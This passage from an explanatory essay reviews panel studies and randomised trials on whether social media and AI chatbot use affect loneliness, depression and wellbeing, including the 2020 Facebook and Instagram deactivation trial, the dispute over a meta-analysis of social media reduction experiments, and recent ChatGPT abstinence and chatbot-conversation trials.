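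Two members of the team later wrote that banning social media for under-16s is unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Platformer reasonably objected that this goes beyond what the data can support. A ban would change use for a whole year group at once, and the model excludes that kind of change. The panel is good evidence against the narrower claim that an ordinary teenager whose use rises from four hours a day to five will be measurably more anxious a year later.

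### Where a random intercept doesn't help

The random intercept removes only causes that stay constant. If classmates start bullying a girl in February, she may spend more time online and still feel worse in the autumn, and a researcher could mistake the extra hours for the cause of her distress. A change that improves her mood and also gives her more time on her phone can hide a real harm.

A panel can also miss effects that fade between waves. If a bad month online raises distress and half of the rise disappears each month, a sixteenth of it remains after four months and almost nothing after a year. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out shorter-term effects with yearly surveys. Among girls in their data, higher-than-usual use went with higher-than-usual symptoms in the same autumn, with a correlation of 0.20 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.04 (no longer distinguishable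 from zero) in the third. That could be harm that fades within months, or unhappy girls going online more. Researchers can't tell which from a same-time correlation, and that was the reason for running a panel.

Teenagers often underestimate their hours, as Platformer notes, and random errors in reported hours shrink the estimated effect of use. The shrinkage is worse in a random-intercept model, which separates out lasting differences between teenagers. Suppose that 50% of the variation in reported hours reflects those lasting differences, 20% reflects real changes from year to year and 30% is misremembering. Real variation makes up 70% of the total but only 40% of what remains once the lasting differences are removed, so a simple estimate of the effect would be about 40% of its true size. A null result from self-reported hours is therefore weaker evidence than its narrow confidence interval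 suggests.

Even with a sound method, the results depend on who takes part. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied the random-intercept model to 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 to 98, in four waves between 2011 and 2022. In that group, more social use of the internet predicted less loneliness at the next wave (−0.07). More social contact, the obvious explanation, did not account for this, so it is unclear what did.

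### Panels of people who talk to chatbots

The first long panel studies of AI companionship found a pattern consistent with harm. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants answered up to four surveys, four months apart, about how often they used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. In any one wave, 26% to 30% reported doing so. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least once, 979 answered all four times.

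People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey wave tended to use chatbots socially more in the next, and people who increased their chatbot use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Isolation and chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other. But the second link appeared only when emotional isolation was measured with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected.

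In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026), Dunn explains this by suggesting that a sense of connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a year of chatting would barely change it, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. This is plausible, but the explanation came after the result, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. A specification curve would be useful here because only one of the two outcome measures shows the harm.

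They did ask about major events such as moving house, a break-up or a new baby, which can cause errors that the random intercept doesn't remove. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more, so break-ups are unlikely to have produced the pattern. Illness or job loss could still have produced it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied heavier users. They recruited 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to confide in them. On all three measures, people who scored higher at the start tended to score higher a year later, and higher scores a year later were associated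 with lower wellbeing. The indirect effect, from early use through later use to wellbeing, was −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for the other two. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person (a link of −0.17 for intensity), and those who did had lower wellbeing. The researchers take this as support for the idea that chatbots displace human company.

Although the study is longitudinal, the order of events is unclear. The researchers measured later use, time spent with others and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the estimated harm rests on correlations within that survey, adjusted for wellbeing a year earlier. Someone who became isolated in the months before the follow-up might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to chatbots more, and Folk and Dunn's first result suggests that this happens. Once the model included later use, early use had no reliable link with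 later wellbeing (−0.03 for intensity, p = 0.51). The researchers also tested their result by replacing later use with simulated mixtures of early and later use. The link stayed negative throughout, which they count as a sign of robustness, but it weakened as the mixture moved towards early use. Reverse causation would produce the same pattern. With only two waves, they also couldn't use random intercepts to separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person.

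Drop-out is the other large problem. Only 439 people came back, a loss of 63%, mostly because participants had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who answered the second. At least part of that fall probably comes from happier people leaving the sample, so comparing the two averages could overstate any decline in satisfaction. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for drop-out with the Heckman correction, a standard method that estimates each person's chance of returning (here partly from their record on Prolific) and adds a term for it to the equations. It can't correct for reasons for leaving that the survey didn't record.

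Participants also had to be existing users, with more than a month on Character.AI and conversations with at least three chatbots, and half had been there for over a year. The 108 who had stopped by the follow-up allow some comparison, but they chose to stop. The study therefore can't show what happens when somebody starts using Character.AI, and it gives no estimate for people who tried it, disliked it and left within a month.

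Two other studies report mixed results. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports that support from chatbots predicted later social anxiety, which predicted later loneliness, but that support also directly predicted less loneliness. The random-intercept model failed to converge, so the results come from a version that can produce such links from lasting differences between students. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a single survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had few human contacts. Among those users, the ones who depended on it emotionally were lonelier. The older adults in both Guangzhou and the Netherlands did better with the technology than the Character.AI users, and nobody yet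 knows whether age, product or method explains the difference.

### Checking the methods against an experiment

To know how far off these methods are, researchers need a case where an experiment has already given the answer. Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, then compared the result with what correlational methods would have shown using their own participants.

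They made the comparison in three ways. First, they used the survey from before the experiment to compare heavier and lighter users, as Orben and Przybylski did in their analyses. Second, they repeated this with control variables. Third, they tested whether people whose use rose between the two surveys also felt worse. The third method follows the same people, as a panel study does, but it relates changes over the same period instead of predicting later distress from earlier use.

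The table, from the online appendix by Allcott and colleagues, gives the estimated effect of using each platform for the average amount of time instead of not at all. The outcome is an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, measured in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean people feel worse.

| Method | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −0.068 | −0.045 |
| One survey, no controls | −0.029 | 0.001 |
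| One survey, with controls | −0.028 | 0.030 |
| Change within each person | −0.026 | −0.048 |

For Facebook, all three correlational methods got the direction of the effect right but underestimated its size by more than half. For Instagram, the plain comparison showed no effect. Adding controls made the estimate worse, because Instagram then appeared to improve people's mood by a statistically significant amount. Comparing changes within each person almost exactly matched the experimental result. That method was therefore accurate for Instagram but not for Facebook, and a researcher could not have predicted this from the survey data.

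The direction of the error isn't consistent either. In an earlier Facebook trial, which two of the same researchers published in 2020, correlational methods substantially overstated the harm. Allcott and colleagues conclude that such methods are "biased in unpredictable directions". Correlational estimates therefore can't be treated as an upper limit on harm, although critics of the case against social media often assume that they always exaggerate it. The near-zero estimate in Manchester might understate the harm and the negative estimates for Character.AI might overstate it, or the reverse.

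Some of the gaps could be chance. The Facebook estimates differ from the experimental one by only about two standard errors, if they are treated as independent, though the gap for Instagram with controls is nearly four. The experiment is also an imperfect standard because it measured how quitting for a few weeks affected individual adults who agreed to do so, which is not quite the same as a long-run association among people who keep using a platform.

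But the test also gave correlational methods better data than most research does. Meta, which owns both platforms, supplied records of how much time people had actually spent on them, so misremembered hours can't explain the errors. The Facebook survey had 19,857 people and the Instagram survey had 15,585, far more than either of the long AI companionship panels. Even so, a researcher who had only the Instagram survey data could have reported harm, no link or a benefit, depending on which of three ordinary methods she used.

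## Trials that pay people to leave social media

The experiment that Allcott and colleagues used to check the survey methods is the largest deactivation trial so far. In such a trial, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a product for a set time and compare them with other users. Because the choice is random, unhappy people are equally likely to be in either group, which removes the main weakness of surveys. But researchers can only recruit people who are willing to leave, and they can't control what those people do with the free time or how they expect to feel.

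### The 2020 election trial

Between 31 August and 12 September 2020, Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million American adults on Facebook and 2.6 million on Instagram. People who clicked read about the study and stated the weekly payment they would want for deactivating their account, for either one week or six. The researchers accepted those who would do it for $25 a week. NORC, a survey organisation, then questioned them about their mood and their politics. (Politics was the trial's main purpose.)

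After this first survey, the researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the other 73%, the control group, $25 to stay off for one week. Meta switched off all the accounts on 23 September, then restored the control group's on 30 September and the rest on 4 November, the day after the election.

The researchers paid the control group to leave as well, so that both groups would see themselves as part of a deactivation study and neither would be much more likely to guess the aim or skip the last survey. The trial therefore compares six weeks away with one week away. If a single week off does lasting good, the control group got some of the benefit too, and the trial understates the effect.

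Participants could return at any time if they gave up the payment, and they could use Messenger and WhatsApp throughout. During the five weeks when only the treatment group still had to stay off the platform to be paid, about 90% of the control group used it on a given day, compared with 15% to 20% of the treatment group, according to Meta's usage records.

NORC ran the final survey from 4 to 18 November. Participants rated how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the answers into an index in which a higher score means a better mood. They had decided in advance to analyse only people who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day, since leaving would hardly affect the others. That left 19,857 people on Facebook, of whom 17,802 answered the final survey, and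 15,585 on Instagram, of whom 13,480 answered it.

### Adjusting for people who came back

Some people accepted the $150 offer and logged in anyway. Leaving them out would undo the randomisation, because someone who can't stay away for six weeks may be lonelier than someone who can. The researchers therefore kept everybody in the group that chance had put them in, and then used an instrumental-variable estimate to allow for the people who came back. They first scored how fully each person stayed away:

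$$D_i = 1 - \frac{U_i}{\bar{U}_C}$$

Here $U_i$ is the share of days between 30 September and 3 November on which person $i$ used the platform, and $\bar{U}_C$ is the control group's average. Someone who never logged in scores 1, and someone who logged in as often as the average control participant scores 0. In its simplest form, the estimate is then

$$\tau = \frac{\bar{Y}_T - \bar{Y}_C}{\bar{D}_T - \bar{D}_C}$$

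The top line is the difference in average mood between the six-week group ($T$) and the control group ($C$). The bottom line is the difference in how fully the two groups stayed away, 0.871 for Facebook and 0.893 for Instagram. Dividing the raw mood gap of about 0.052 SD on Facebook by 0.871 gives an estimated effect of 0.060 SD. The study's full equation also adjusts for each person's mood at the start, which mattered on Facebook because the six-week group happened to begin in a slightly worse mood.

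The method assumes that the offer changed people's mood only by keeping them off the platform, but the extra $125 might cheer people up a little by itself. The result applies to people who stayed off the platform because of the money, and it compares never using it with using it as much as the control group did.

### The results

| Improvement after leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Mood index | 0.060 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.041 SD (p = 0.016) |
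| Happier | 0.064 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.044 SD (p = 0.030) |
| Less depressed | 0.039 SD (p = 0.018) | 0.026 SD (p = 0.156) |
| Less anxious | 0.028 SD (p = 0.110) | 0.024 SD (p = 0.205) |

The gains were largest for happiness and smallest for anxiety, although the argument about teenagers is mostly about depression and anxiety.

The mood index was one of 61 outcomes, most of them political, that the researchers had listed before seeing the results. If leaving had no effect on any of them, about three would still be statistically significant (p < 0.05) by chance. Allcott and colleagues therefore also report q-values, which adjust for the number of tests. After this adjustment, the effect on mood remains significant for Facebook (q = 0.002) but not for Instagram (q = 0.139). A researcher who had set out to study only mood could reasonably use the unadjusted figures, which the paper also gives.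 By either measure, the evidence for an average effect is much weaker for Instagram than for Facebook.

The most quoted figure is for women aged 18 to 24, whose mood improved by 0.111 SD (p = 0.002) when they left Instagram, more than twice the estimate for any other group. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a test for differences among the four age and sex groups gave p = 0.062. They did have a reason to look, because public worry about Instagram already centred on young women. But people over 35 gained more than younger users from leaving Facebook (p = 0.046), and nobody had been especially worried about them. On its own, the Instagram finding is little more than a good reason to run another trial with young women.

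For any one person, these effects are about as small as the 0.05 SD shift in the first invented example. On the original questions, the average change equals about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, and leaving Facebook improved it about a fifth as much.

Allcott and colleagues also compare their results with the national trend. On a standard set of questions about distress, Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. The estimated effect of leaving Instagram at that age is about 17% as large. But the trial measured what five extra weeks away did for individuals just before an election, and a whole country adopting Instagram over 15 years could have had a quite different effect. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that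 Instagram caused 17% of the decline, since its share could be larger or smaller.

Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) write in a newspaper article, *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, that even their co-authors disagree about how far the trial's results extend to other settings. Allcott and Gentzkow themselves think the trial adds to the evidence that social media contributed to the wider decline.

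### What randomisation didn't fix

Under 1% of the people Meta invited ended up in the analysis (0.19% on Facebook and 0.60% on Instagram). Most never clicked on the invitation. The researchers weighted the sample to match each platform's users on race, party, education and amount of use, but weighting cannot correct for why people chose to take part. People who already wanted a break might benefit more than most from leaving. The sample also excludes people who wanted more than $25 a week, who might be those who would gain most from leaving or those who would miss the platform most.

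The results are also hard to interpret because people moved to other apps. About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones in enough detail to measure this. Leaving Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app time by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, essentially all of which went to other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and web browsing. If young women felt better without Instagram, the likely reason is something about Instagram itself, since they probably spent no more time with friends. A trial that blocked all of these apps might find a larger effect, as Allcott and Gentzkow point out, but nobody can estimate its size from this one.

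Participants also knew which group they were in. People who have read for years that social media is bad for them may report feeling better after leaving because they expect to. Paying the control group to leave for a week reduces this problem, as does placing three questions about mood in a long survey about politics, but the researchers say they can't rule it out. Meta faced the same problem in its own 2020 trial, which became public through a lawsuit. According to Haidt and Rausch, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then dropped the work, calling the findings "tainted" by media coverage of the company. That objection is reasonable for a one-week trial, but it would be more convincing if Meta had then run a better one. If expectations also inflated the election trial's result, the true gain from leaving is even smaller than 0.060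 SD, which limits how much harm that trial can have missed through flawed design.

Drop-out was uneven too. About 10% of the Facebook sample and 13% of the Instagram sample skipped the final survey, and people in the six-week group were about two percentage points more likely to answer it. To test how much this could matter, the researchers removed the surplus respondents from the six-week group, assuming first that they were the happiest people in it and then that they were the unhappiest. The Facebook improvement stayed above zero in both cases. The Instagram improvement did not, but the worst case was still only a tiny harm from leaving, of at most 0.025 SD.

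The timing of the answers may matter more. Someone who filled in the survey on 18 November was describing the past four weeks, and her account had been open again for two of them. That would make leaving look less helpful than it was. The six-week group also tended to answer earlier, when the election result was affecting people's mood, although adjusting for the answer date made little difference.

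Finally, the trial estimates only a short-run individual effect, because participants left for a few weeks while everyone else stayed online.

### How it compares with earlier trials

Allcott and Gentzkow had run a similar trial with 1,661 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections, and published it in 2020. They paid the treatment group to leave Facebook for four weeks. The estimated improvement was 0.09 SD, a little larger than in the later trial, but a calculation from the sample size gives a standard error of about 0.05, so the two results are compatible. Recruitment was no better than in the later trial, as the researchers showed adverts to 1.9 million people and randomised 2,897.

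The second, larger trial changed two conclusions from the first. In 2018, people who began in a worse mood gained more from leaving, but the 2020 trial found no reliable difference by starting mood. Participants in 2018 also reported spending much of their freed time offline. Phone tracking in 2020 showed that participants spent most of their freed time on other apps, so at least some of the 2018 reports may have been wrong.

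Allcott and colleagues found only seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average improvement across these trials, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD. The smallest estimate, 0.02 SD, came from a trial of 151 people, and the largest, 0.47 SD, came from a trial of 140. A simple trial with 140 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.47 SD or larger. If researchers are less likely to publish small trials that find no effect, the published estimates will be too high on average.

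### Twenty-seven experiments and several answers

In 2024 Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that reducing social media use improved wellbeing by 0.088 standard deviations on average, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval includes zero, he concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting down would help adolescents, and he wrote on Twitter that doing so had no impact on mental health. This goes too far, because the interval is compatible with no effect but also with one three times as large as the effect of leaving Facebook in the election trial.

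Haidt and Rausch replied in a three-part series on their newsletter, After Babel, titled *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024). Their collaborator David Stein wrote the last part. Jané (2024) then criticised both sides in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, where he says that he knows nothing about the social media literature and is checking only the statistics.

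Jané reproduced Ferguson's average almost exactly, using a random-effects model:

$$d_i = \delta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{h^2 + v_i}$$

Each experiment's measured effect $d_i$ is its own true effect $\delta_i$ plus chance error. The model allows the true effects to differ, with variance $h^2$, and estimates their average, $\mu$. Each experiment's weight $w_i$ in that average depends on $h^2$ and on $v_i$, the variance of its chance error. Jané estimates that 95% of the true effects lie between −0.41 and 0.59, a range so wide that we can infer little from the average of 0.088 about any particular kind of experiment.

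A trial's size therefore has little effect on its weight. The 2018 Facebook trial, with 1,661 people, gets less than twice the weight of an experiment with 86. The 2020 election trial wasn't in Ferguson's set, but if it had been, its 17,802 Facebook users would have given it only about 4% more weight than the 2018 trial. This weighting makes sense if the experiments measure different things, because a precise estimate from one then reveals little about the others. It also means that a few small, odd experiments can move the average.

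Some of the dispute is about the numbers Ferguson entered for each trial. Haidt and Rausch say in the second part of the After Babel series that he entered 600 participants for a trial that 297 people finished, and 80 for one that had 40. Ferguson agreed to change two of the five sample sizes they questioned. He had also entered an effect of zero for a trial whose researchers reported less depression and more life satisfaction. He told his critics that he had lacked details from the researchers and that the groups' averages had largely converged after six months.

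His critics, Haidt and Rausch, also made mistakes. In the first version of their post, they averaged the experiments without weighting them and gave no confidence intervals. When Jané weighted the ten trials that Haidt and Rausch had classed as lasting two weeks or more, the average benefit fell from 0.204 to 0.177 standard deviations, and its confidence interval just included zero. Haidt and Rausch updated the post.

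The correction that changed Ferguson's headline is mainly about what to compare social media use with. In that experiment, 40 students spent half an hour on each of four activities: walking on a treadmill, studying, using social media and sitting in a quiet room doing nothing. Their mood fell while they used social media and fell further while they did nothing. Ferguson compared these two conditions and recorded a benefit from social media of 0.365 SD, the largest in his set. Stein, in the third part of the After Babel series, instead compared students' mood before and after using social media and recorded a harm of 0.27 SD. Stein's reading is closer to that of the researchers who ran the experiment, one of whom backed him by email. But both comparisons depend on an assumption about what people would otherwise be doing, and the same issue makes the Instagram trial hard to interpret.

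| Experiments pooled, all from Ferguson's set | Average benefit of less social media | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 27, as Ferguson entered them | 0.088 SD | −0.018 to 0.197 |
| All 27, with the quiet-room experiment changed | 0.106 SD | 0.002 to 0.210 |
| 25, with two effect sizes and three sample sizes changed | 0.146 SD | 0.048 to 0.244 |
| The 10 trials classed as lasting two weeks or more, weighted | 0.177 SD | −0.005 to 0.360 |
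| The 11 trials that measured depression or anxiety | 0.26 SD | 0.13 to 0.40 |

Stein looked for and found errors that had lowered the average. It's not clear that anybody looked as hard for errors that had raised it. Stein concedes that the last row is only weak evidence, because Ferguson had averaged depression and anxiety with other outcomes, such as loneliness, and wouldn't say which outcomes he had used for each trial.

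The larger disagreement is about which outcomes and studies to pool. Haidt and Rausch object, as they have elsewhere, to blending different outcomes, because Ferguson averaged anxiety and depression with life satisfaction and passing mood. This seems right, since a trial must measure depression to test a hypothesis about it. They also object to pooling trials that last several weeks with experiments in which people look at Facebook for ten minutes, which seems right too.

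Their third objection is weaker. They want to set aside the shortest trials because they expect people who quit to feel worse for the first few days, as in drug withdrawal. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, split Ferguson's data at one week. According to Haidt and Rausch, shorter trials made people worse by 0.175 SD and longer ones made them better by 0.156 SD. But Haidt and Rausch had split the same data at two weeks. Jané (2024), in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, points out that such cut-offs are arbitrary, and that moving Haidt and Rausch's from "two weeks or more" to "more than two weeks" roughly halves the benefit. When he treated length as a number of weeks, each extra week added only 0.001 SD.

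Jané's result is also shaky. Nearly three-quarters of the variation in length across his 20 trials comes from a single ten-week trial. Haidt and Rausch regard that trial as a failed experiment, because participants cut down on three apps but then spent more time on their devices overall. Jané also entered two trials as lasting one week, though he had grouped them with the multi-week trials earlier in the same post and Stein lists them at three and four weeks. Both trials found above-average benefits, so correcting the entries would tilt his line slightly upwards. This set has too few long trials to establish whether the benefit grows with time.

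Jané set out to recalculate every effect on depression and anxiety in an open analysis that anyone could correct. He has since withdrawn the first results, and the page for *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety* cites concerns about data quality.

### Newer estimates

Other researchers have since avoided most of these problems by pooling only trials in which people cut down or quit. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined the 32 trials behind Haidt and Rausch's estimate of 0.22 SD and found an average improvement of 0.17 SD across all measures of wellbeing, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.27. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pooled 35 trials and reports improvements of 0.22 SD for depression and 0.19 SD for anxiety. Longer trials reduced depression more in that analysis, whereas Burnell and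 colleagues found no consistent pattern by length. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) pooled ten trials that measured depression and also found a benefit.

Ferguson's null result therefore seems to result from what he pooled. Researchers now disagree about what an effect of this size means. Burnell and colleagues call their estimates small and see only weak support for restricting social media, while Haidt and Rausch infer a large national burden of depression from the same trials.

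None of these pooled analyses can include the election trial, because it had more participants on Facebook alone than any of them had in total. Its Facebook effect was about a third of Burnell and colleagues' average, and its Instagram effect about a quarter. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in effects, since many smaller trials restricted several platforms at once and recruited students. Part may come from unpublished null results, or from participants' expectations in trials whose control groups gave up nothing. If Haidt and Rausch's calculation used 0.060 SD instead of 0.22 SD, it would give a fall in depression of about a tenth rather than a third. That much smaller fall would still be large across millions of people.

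### No trials on the age group in question

As governments were introducing age limits, the clinical psychologist Monika Neff Lind and her colleagues Stephen Schueller and Candice Odgers reviewed the experiments that restricted social media use. They concluded in *We don’t know how social media bans will affect youth* (2026) that researchers had excluded the young people whom the bans would cover. According to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*, they found 40 randomised experiments, none of which included anyone under 16, and the average restriction lasted about 16 days. Eight experiments found no effect, and another eight found that people felt worse, for example lonelier or less satisfied with life.

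Stein had left loneliness out of his count. Among 26 results for depression or anxiety in 17 trials, 62% were significant improvements and none was a significant harm. The two counts can both be right, because quitting may ease depression and still leave people lonelier.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, one expert says Lind and her colleagues are inconsistent because they reject trials on adults as support for bans, then use the same trials to argue that restriction has small effects. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to Haidt and Rausch, who used results from young adults to estimate depression among adolescents. The average age in Burnell and colleagues' trials was 23. Perhaps the closest evidence comes from a trial that Haidt and Rausch single out, in which 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either cut their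 social media use to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut down became less depressed and less anxious and slept better. Nobody knows whether a 13-year-old would respond the same way. She may be more sensitive to what she sees online, and may also depend on it more to keep her friends.

Researchers have started to ask younger people to cut down on social media, but not yet in studies that show cause and effect. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) describes the three restrictions used in British pilots with 13-to-17-year-olds: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and complete removal of the apps.

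Schowalter, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Social media reduction and friendship outcomes in youth*, studied even younger people. They asked 480 people, most of them at school and some as young as ten, to give up social media for two weeks, and asked 293 others to carry on. Only 483 of the 773 gave answers that could be matched across both surveys. Many of those asked to stop didn't, so the researchers regrouped everyone by what they had actually done. Those who cut down by at least half an hour a day reported slightly more and better friendships afterwards (gains of 0.28 and 0.21 SD), while those who got below half an hour a day reported no change. Moderation may work better than quitting, or the friendships of those who chose to cut down, and managed it, may already have been going well. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping people in the groups they had been randomly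 assigned to. Schowalter and colleagues therefore present their comparison as observational.

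## Trials that add or remove AI assistants

Most trials of social media take the product away from people who already use it. With AI assistants, researchers can still either pay regular users to stop or ask people to talk to a chatbot more than they otherwise would.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the design of the 2020 election trial to ChatGPT. They paid one group to go without AI assistants for 14 days and a control group to do so for one day. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific and invited the 1,250 who qualified, of whom 625 took part between May and July 2026. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant, have used it for at least a month, spend at least 15 minutes a day on it, browse mainly in Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for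 $40 a week. At that rate, the 14-day group could earn $80 and the control group $5.71.

A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also read the list of recent conversations on each participant's ChatGPT account, including chats on phones and other devices, and the researchers counted any message sent during the abstinence period as a breach. They also asked participants whether they had used an assistant, which was the only way to detect the use of another company's assistant on a phone. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group complied fully.

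| Outcome | Effect of 14 days off, compared with one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | 0.028 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 SD | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 SD | 0.576 |

Mood and general wellbeing didn't change detectably. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the effect they found on loneliness. Surveying everyone repeatedly made the loneliness estimate more precise than the sample size suggests, but the p-value still implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. When a true effect is near the limit of what a trial can detect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

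The participants mostly weren't using ChatGPT for company. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant displaces small practical exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for an idea. Their evidence is mainly what the 14-day group wrote at the end. In 7.7% of the answers, people described turning to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, and in 18.8% they described seeking more contact in general. Others credited free time and fewer distractions (9.2%). But 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives, about as many as reported an improvement (41.5%). Displacement is a plausible explanation, but only a minority of participants described it directly. Unlike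 Allcott and colleagues, the researchers didn't track phones, so the figures for socialising and work are what people remembered.

Drop-out is a bigger problem. In the 14-day group, 86% answered the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The researchers had paid the control group for a day off partly to prevent such a gap. In the Facebook trial, the gap was only about two percentage points. The researchers adjusted for missing answers in two ways and got similar estimates, but both adjustments assume that the recorded data explain why people left. Allcott and colleagues' worst-case test would remove the surplus respondents, about 14% of those who answered in the 14-day group. If those were the least lonely people in the group, and scores follow a bell curve, removing them would raise average loneliness by about 0.25 SD. Adjusting for each person's starting score would shrink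 that figure, but probably not below 0.10 SD. The worst case is unlikely, but the trial can't rule it out.

Two weeks after the trial, 442 people answered another survey, and the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD (p = 0.016). That group also reported using AI less. However, the ChatGPT records that 326 respondents agreed to share showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Loneliness may have stayed lower because people resumed the habit of seeing friends and kept it up after their assistants returned. Selective drop-out could also explain the lower loneliness.

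The estimate covers American adults who do paid online surveys, rely on ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks and would give it up for $40 a week or less. It leaves out people who would want more than that to go a week without AI because of their jobs or habits, and it provides little evidence about people who use chatbots for companionship. Everyone around the participants kept their assistants, so the estimate also measures only the effect of an individual going without one.

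### People asked to confide in a chatbot

The largest trial that adds AI is French. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with a generative AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365 in a Fortune report, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those asked to use AI could choose any tool and kept their own count of the days on which they talked to it. The researchers never saw the conversations.

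Fréget and colleagues set out two opposite predictions in their pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Talking to an AI might help people sort out their worries and then get on better with others, or it might encourage brooding and replace human company. The results fit the second prediction. People in the chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time with friends and family, although they rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

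These effects may be small. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. In a sample that size, even an effect of about 0.04 SD can be statistically significant. A trial of diffuse harm has to be able to detect effects this small, but consistent significant results show the direction of the harm much more clearly than its importance.

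The plan specified an intention-to-treat estimate, which, unlike Allcott and colleagues' figures, doesn't adjust for people who didn't comply. The trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes the treatment as a nudge, and the estimate is the effect of that nudge. A health service deciding whether to recommend chatbots to lonely people would want that figure, because some of its patients would ignore the advice too.

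The control group did nothing new, which makes the cause harder to identify. The chatbot group got both an AI and a set time each day to dwell on their own lives, and keeping a diary might have lowered their mood too. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with better comparisons, in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. A trial that compared the chatbot only with journaling could have missed its disadvantage compared with a human partner.

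Fréget and colleagues also gave the task to people who might never have chosen it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether that matters. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people in the analysis, those who talked to an AI rated the conversation more highly than those who talked to a stranger only if they had wanted an AI. The French average may therefore overstate the harm to people who choose to use chatbots. It could also understate that harm, since these people may talk to chatbots for much longer.

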